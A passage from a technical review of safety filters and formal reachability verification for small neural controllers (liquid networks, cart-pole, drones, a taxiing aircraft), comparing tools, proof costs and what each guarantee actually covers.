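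In the driving study, the team dropped the command limits during training and restored them afterwards, and acknowledged that unfamiliar inputs could still leave the program without a solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, instead train the rates so that the program stays solvable, using a measure that also scores how well the controller completes its task. Their guarantee also covers timed goals, such as reaching a region within a given interval. The results come from simulation. The proof in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) applies to an exact barrier function and depends on the program having a solution. It does not carry over to the neural approximation that the aircraft use unless training ensures that the approximation never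 errs on the unsafe side.

The condition must also hold between control steps, but the filter checks it only at each step. BarrierNet dipped below the 1.8-second limit during these unchecked intervals, and Xiao and colleagues name them as a possible cause of the crashes that still occurred with true positions. Solving the program at every solver step, as in their work on neural differential equations, shortens the time between checks, but a strict proof still needs a bound on what happens within a step.

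Another problem is that the network can undermine the filter through the learned rates, even though it cannot do so through its proposed command. The full condition for acceleration commands includes a term for how fast the first rate is changing, but BarrierNet sets this term to zero in its robot tasks. Suppose the car is 10 metres from the line at 5 metres per second, driving exactly at the limit with both rates at 0.5, and the network then lowers both to 0.3. Without the term, the filter requires too little braking, and the car crosses the line five seconds later at about 0.45 metres per second.

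### The filter's property or the network's

When their premises hold, these proofs establish a property of the filter acting on a model of the plant. BarrierNet's theorem does not depend on the type of network, so it applies equally to a liquid network, an LSTM, or a source of random commands. With random commands, the plant would make no progress, but the filter would still keep it in the safe set.

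In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flight-tested a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16 with a human pilot. The filter continually calculates whether the jet could still return to safe flight using a fixed backup manoeuvre. As the margin shrinks, it blends that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, and it can take over completely. This method avoids the quadratic program and accounts for the limits on the jet's controls, but it still needs a model of the aircraft. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the jet within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The tests gave no assurance about the pilot's judgement. The same filter could supervise an AI controller, but this would likewise give no assurance about the controller itself.

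The forward-invariance method is harder to classify as enforcement around the network, because it changes the network's own weights. But the trained weights alone still break the constraints, as the negative margins in the table show, so the guarantee belongs to the network together with the program that corrects it at every step. *FI-ODE* (2022) instead trains a neural differential equation so that trajectories on the boundary of a chosen set head inward. It then certifies this condition over the whole boundary, using sampled points and a check that covers the states between them. The certificate describes the trained equation itself, as a reachtube does for an LTC.

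The driving and drone experiments with liquid networks described earlier had no barrier layer. Adding one could make such a controller safer, but the safety guarantee would not depend on the controller's 19 neurons or their time constants. In a system that steers by camera, the guarantee would depend on the encoder's accuracy.

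## Does small size make a controller verifiable?

A safety filter leaves the network behind it unproved. Liquid networks appeal to people who want a proof about the network itself, because a controller with 19 neurons looks small enough to check completely. The argument from size has four premises:

- A liquid controller needs only a few neurons.
- The number of neurons largely determines how much computation a proof takes.
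- The small recurrent part is the part of the controller that needs verifying.
- The variables of the model are enough to state the safety property.

The cart-pole with an eight-neuron LTC is the easiest case for the argument that small size makes a controller verifiable. It has no camera, and "the pole has fallen" is a condition on one of its twelve variables. Sound tools still got no further than about half a second with it, so something other than neuron count must make verification difficult. Cars and drones that steer by camera add an encoder, and their unsafe sets are much harder to write down.

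### How few neurons a controller needs

The claim about neurons accurately describes these networks. The one that drove the car has 19 neurons, and the 2024 drone networks have 34. Whether other designs need more is less clear, because the LSTM and the CT-RNN that drove the same car had 64 units each, and the comparison does not show how either would drive with 19. Ordinary recurrent networks can also be small when the task is simple. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained one with eight units to steady two carts connected by springs and dampers.

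### What drives the cost of a proof

The computation in a reachability proof is roughly a product:

cost ≈ (pieces of the starting set) × (time steps) × (work per step)

A feedforward controller has no memory, so extra neurons mainly increase the work per step. The tool pushes its set through more layers, but the closed loop has the same state variables. In a liquid controller, every neuron is a state variable, so each extra neuron increases the work per step and can also multiply the number of pieces when the tool splits its set. Halving the range of each of twelve variables once gives 4,096 pieces.

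Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, measured how extra state variables affect verification time. They ran their tool NNVODE, a sound verifier for networks that mix ordinary layers with differential equations, on three models of a damped oscillator. Each model had the same two hidden layers of 20 neurons inside its differential equation, but the models had two, three and four state variables respectively. NNVODE's fastest method took 34 seconds for two variables, 146 for three and 441 for four. Its three other methods did not finish the four-variable model within two hours.

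State variables slow verification mainly when the equations are nonlinear. The same team verified image classifiers that contain a differential equation with up to 2,704 state variables, taking about 18 minutes per image. Those equations are linear, so every run has the same sensitivity matrix F, and a tool can compute F once and apply it to the whole set. This shortcut doesn't work for an LTC, because its equation multiplies x by f, which depends on the neurons' states.

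Verification time can depend as much on the plant model as on the controller. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified the same feedforward network, from the ARCH competition's cruise-control benchmark, with three models of the cars' motion. The proof took 0.86 seconds with a linear model learned from data, 14.9 seconds with the original equations, and 998.7 seconds with a learned nonlinear model.

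Two networks of the same size can also differ widely in how hard they are to verify. In the 2026 ARCH competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, steered a simulated robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points, which makes a controller less sensitive to small changes. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

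Stiffness increases the number of time steps, as it did for the LTC cart-pole. A higher control frequency can also increase overestimation, since each update of the command can add some. A controller that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 500 updates in ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent updates are why most tools failed on a cart-pole with a feedforward controller, even though the loop has only four state variables.

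Adding neurons does not add dimensions to the starting set, because a real controller resets its neurons to zero. The set has to cover only the plant's variables, of which the cart-pole has four. Once the loop runs, though, the neurons' states spread out along with the plant's, and the tool has to track how they are related. For the LTC cart-pole, the exact reachable set is a four-dimensional sheet in twelve-dimensional space, which boxes and ellipsoids approximate poorly. A proof that covers all time also needs a region containing every combination of plant and neuron states the loop can return to.

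Small networks also make it possible to compute reachable sets exactly, without overestimating them. Zhang and Xu do this for recurrent networks whose units use the ReLU function, max(0, z). Such a unit is linear as long as z stays positive or stays negative. If z can take either sign, the method has to consider both cases, so each such unit can double the number of cases.

In Zhang and Xu's example, an eight-unit network controls the carts and a four-unit network models them. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The number of undecided units was 3 at the second step, then 5, 6 and 9. After only 0.4 seconds, the nine undecided units can produce 512 cases. They note that the number of undecided units grows with the starting set, the network and the number of steps.

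The tool limits this growth by capping how many units it treats exactly. For each of the others, it replaces the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. If the unit's input z lies between α < 0 and β > 0, the triangle has area −αβ/2. The area is 0.5 for inputs from −1 to 1 and 0.05 for inputs from −0.1 to 1. The tool treats the units with the largest triangles exactly, because approximating them would lose the most precision.

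With the exact sets, Zhang and Xu could identify the starting states from which the carts enter a chosen unsafe region at the fifth step. The method does not carry over directly to liquid networks because their sigmoid and tanh curves are not made of a few straight pieces, so a tool would have to approximate them. The proof also covers only the network that imitates the carts and does not bound the difference between that network and the real carts.

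### What general tools can do with continuous-time networks

NNVODE uses CORA to enclose the solutions of nonlinear differential equations in zonotopes, symmetrical many-sided shapes that can turn and stretch with the set of solutions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared it with Flow\*, GoTube and JuliaReach on benchmarks including a cart-pole from the LRT-NG work, with starting states within 0.0001 of the centre. They do not specify the controller, but it was probably the eight-neuron CT-RNN.

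For a two-second horizon, JuliaReach took 36 seconds, NNVODE 14 minutes and GoTube 51 minutes. Flow\* did not finish even 0.1 seconds of the cart-pole's motion within the two-hour limit. JuliaReach is a sound, general-purpose tool, and if the controller was the CT-RNN, JuliaReach reached twice the horizon that the LRT-NG paper reported for that network. Computing time for NNVODE and GoTube grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

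GoTube also produced the largest enclosures in most of the comparisons, partly because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set its tightness factor μ to 1.5, while GoTube's developers mostly used 1.1. The ranking is rough, since Manzanas Lopez's team acknowledges that they are not experts on every tool and tried only three to five settings per benchmark. They specified no unsafe set for the cart-pole.

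TNODEV, the verifier that Sayed and colleagues released in June 2026, does check a safe set. It first simulates runs from the corners, the centre and random points of the starting box, and reports a failure if any run ends outside the safe set. Otherwise it encloses the states reachable from the whole box. If the enclosure does not fit inside the safe set, TNODEV splits the box in two and tries each half, continuing until every piece passes or the budget runs out.

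This works only if each enclosure can be computed quickly. TNODEV doubles the system of equations, so that one copy of the variables follows the lower limits of the box and the other the upper limits, and solves the doubled system once. On a two-variable spiral, this took 0.3 seconds, against 4.2 for NNV 2.0 and 25 for CORA, but the box was about four times as wide as their enclosures. TNODEV uses an ordinary numerical solver, and Sayed and colleagues do not describe a bound on the solver's error, so the method is strictly sound only for exact solutions of the equations.

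The benchmarks were two spirals, a five-variable network that settles at a fixed point, two versions of the cruise-control problem, the cart-pole and two image classifiers. None of them involves a liquid network. The cart-pole's controller is the CT-RNN, again with every variable within 0.0001 of the centre. The safe set limits all twelve variables and requires the pole's tilt to lie between −0.9 and 1.1 degrees.

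The number of pieces and the running time depended heavily on how the tool chose which variable to cut. Always cutting the widest variable produced 1,019 pieces and took 2.7 minutes. Multiplying each variable's width by the largest slope with respect to it, then cutting the variable with the highest product, produced only 32 pieces and took 56 seconds. Most of the twelve variables evidently contributed little to the overestimate, which gives some support to the idea that a tool can avoid the worst effects of dimension.

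The result is weaker evidence of safety than "verified" suggests. TNODEV checks the safe set only at the final time, so a run that left the set and came back would pass. Sayed and colleagues also do not state the time horizon for the cart-pole. If it was below about 0.9 seconds, a controller that applied no force would also have passed, because the pole would not yet have tilted by 1.1 degrees.

### A drone with 192 neurons

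Network size and verification difficulty are most mismatched in the ARCH competition's drone benchmark. The plant is a quadrotor with twelve state variables, as many as the LTC cart-pole loop has. The controller is a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it updates its commands every 0.1 seconds. If the network reads all twelve variables, it has about 9,300 parameters, nearly nine times as many as the recurrent part of the 19-neuron driving network.

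The drone's three position and three velocity variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. Within five seconds, it has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay in that range. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only when the starting range was a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables. For the same network, the difficulty of verification therefore depended heavily on both the tool and the size of the starting set.

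This starting range is 4,000 times as wide as the LTC cart-pole's. The drone's network is easier to verify despite its size because it has no memory, so the tool needs to keep only a set of drone states after each update.

CORA also proved a ten-second property for the competition's cart-pole, which has a feedforward controller. The pole could start up to 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees) from vertical, 400 times the radius of the LTC's starting ball. The proof took less than four minutes and covered 40 percent of the benchmark's original range in each variable. No other tool verified the benchmark. The two results are not a controlled comparison, because the competition's pole also has friction, which makes the plant easier than the one in the LTC analysis.

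These controllers cannot work with incomplete readings. The verified drone receives its exact position, speed and orientation. It has no camera, and the model includes no wind or obstacles. A drone that steers by camera needs memory to judge its speed, so a verification tool could not discard the controller's neuron states after each update.

The competition's controllers are all feedforward. Sasaki and colleagues describe them as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. One unsolved problem, in which a spacecraft approaches another, has only four state variables. It is difficult because the spacecraft's speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the other.

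### The encoder and the camera

Verifying only the recurrent part of the driving controller is not enough, because it leaves out the encoder, which contains almost 99 percent of the parameters. With a camera in the loop, the car is safe only if the encoder's errors never cause the 19 neurons to steer it off the road.

The best argument that small size helps is that the proof could be divided in two. The first proof would show that at every position on the road the encoder's 32 outputs stay within known limits, and the second would show that the 19 neurons and the car stay safe for any outputs within those limits. The small recurrent network would make the second proof easier. But the first would have to cover every image the camera could record at each position, in any light and weather, and no equation describes that set of images.

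Dropping the limits on the encoder's output does not help, because the proof must then allow for steering that is consistently wrong. An aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and stays 10 degrees off course drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If it starts on the centre line of a 20-metre-wide strip, it leaves the strip in under 12 seconds.

Verifying the encoder near a single image is feasible. NNVODE can propagate sets of inputs through convolutional layers and a linear differential equation in one pass. For one classifier, it proved that none of 50 test images would change class if every pixel changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Verifying a controller in closed loop, however, also requires a model of the images, because each command affects the next image the controller receives.

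*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses such a model from an earlier study by Katz and colleagues. The test case is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a wing-mounted camera. A trained image generator stands in for the camera. It turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings into a picture of the taxiway. The controller estimates the position and heading error from this picture, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering angle. Together, the generator and controller form one network with seven layers and only four inputs, which verification tools can analyse.

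The generator produces grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The real camera images are in colour and have 200 by 360 pixels, and the driving network received 46,800 numbers per image.

For the proof, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the range of positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and calculate which cells the aircraft can reach from each one in a single step. They then trace these links backwards from the edge of the runway. Any cell the search does not reach is safe for all time, provided the model is right.

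The share of cells that they could verify fell as the controller ran faster:

| Updates per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells verified | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

The loss at 100 updates per second comes from an error that accumulates with every step of the analysis, not from worse steering. If the 128 cells span 20 metres, each is about 16 centimetres wide. In a hundredth of a second, an aircraft 10 degrees off course moves sideways by less than one centimetre. But it could have started at the edge of its cell, so the analysis has to allow a move into the next cell at every step. In the analysis, the aircraft can therefore drift sideways at 16 metres per second.

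The figure for continuous control comes from a different method, which fits a linear formula to the network's steering in each cell and adds a margin for the difference between the two. CORA can then compute the aircraft's motion using the formula instead of the network, and the analysis rounds to whole cells less often.

This result is sound only if the network's steering stays within the margin. The researchers tried to prove that it does with two leading tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80 percent of the cells, neither tool could prove or disprove it, even with alpha-beta-CROWN's time limit raised to 12 hours. For a few cells, the tools found an input that exceeded the margin by about 5 percent. When the researchers widened all the margins by 10 percent, the verified share dropped only to 83 percent, but most cells still lack a proof that the steering stays within the margin.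 The study demonstrates how a full proof could work for a network that reads 128 pixels.

The taxiing network has no memory, so its grid needs only two variables. Extending the grid method to a liquid controller would require adding a dimension for each neuron's state. With 19 neurons and only two cells per neuron, the grid would grow by a factor of 2^19, to about 8.6 billion cells, so a method without a grid would be necessary.

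Putting an image generator in front of the encoder is still the most promising way to verify liquid networks with cameras, because even a large encoder then becomes a function of a few state variables. The proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce, and a separate argument would have to connect those to the real camera. Snow on the taxiway or glare in the lens would fall outside the proof unless the generator had learned to produce them.

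### An unsafe set over pixels

For the driving network, "the variables of the model", read literally, are the neurons' states and 46,800 pixel values, and neither can be used to define "the car is off the road". A photograph taken with two wheels on the grass has different pixel values at dusk, in rain or in autumn, and no manageable list of inequalities picks out exactly the off-road images. A second network could learn to tell on-road images from off-road ones, but the proof would then depend on that network classifying images correctly.

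Tools can check a different property over pixels, called local robustness, meaning that the output changes only slightly or not at all for every image within a small distance of a given one. Sayed and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. TNODEV verified about 60 percent of the images and NNV 2.0 almost all of them. With twice the permitted change, TNODEV verified one image in 50, while NNV 2.0 stayed near its earlier rate.

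For a steering network, the corresponding property might be that the angle changes by less than one degree. Proving this would be useful, but it would fall far short of showing that the car is safe on the road. The strongest noise in the car's test laps typically changed a pixel by more than half the brightness range, about 280 times the limit of 0.5. Local robustness also covers only one recorded image at a time, and a network that consistently steers off the road would satisfy it.

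An image-based controller does not need an unsafe set over pixels, because safety depends on where the vehicle is. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues make this point, and their own unsafe set is a limit on the aircraft's sideways position. Small size can make such a controller verifiable when there are equations for how the vehicle moves and a model of the image the camera produces in each state. A taxiway with a painted centre line allows both. For the drone that flew to a red chair through a wood, the state would have to include the position of every tree and the light on the leaves, or the image model would have to cover all of their variations.

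Other sensors make this easier. The Shenzhen group's drone with 32 liquid units reads a laser scanner, which measures distances directly. An unsafe set could be as simple as "some reading is below 0.3 metres". A proof would still need a model of how the readings change as the drone moves, but a corridor's geometry is far simpler to describe than its appearance. Of the liquid controllers that have flown, this one is probably the best candidate for closed-loop verification.

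### From the cart-pole to the car

Neuron count does not predict the strength of a system's guarantee. The table compares the analysed networks with the driving and drone networks. In the rows without a camera, "starting set" means a range of values for the state variables. For the real car and drones, it means the places where the test runs began.

| System | Neurons | Encoder | Starting set | Horizon | Guarantee | Unsafe set checked |
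|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, LTC, with LRT-NG | 8 | none | ball of radius 0.0001 | 0.35 s, at most 0.57 s | sound | no |
| Cart-pole, LTC, with GoTube | 8 | none | ball of radius 0.0001 | 10 s | statistical, nominally 95% per time stamp | no |
| Cart-pole, probably CT-RNN, with JuliaReach | 8 | none | within 0.0001 in each variable | 2 s | sound | no |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN, with TNODEV | 8 | none | within 0.0001 in each variable | not stated | sound, solver error aside | yes, at the final time only |
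| CT-RNN that reproduces an oscillation, with GoTube | 16, no plant | none | a ball | 2 s | statistical | no |
| Simulated drone, feedforward, with CORA | 192 | none | within 0.4 in six of twelve variables | 5 s | sound | yes, altitude |
| Taxiing aircraft, feedforward, generated images | seven layers, with the generator | inside the controller | grid over position and heading | unlimited | incomplete, with no proof of the margin for about 80% of cells | yes, leaving the runway |
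| Real car, NCP | 19 | 79,420 parameters | one spot on the track | one lap | none, about eleven test laps | no, testers counted departures |
| Real drones, liquid networks | 34 in the 2024 version | yes | about 10 m from a red chair | 30 s to arrive | none, 40 flights per place | no |
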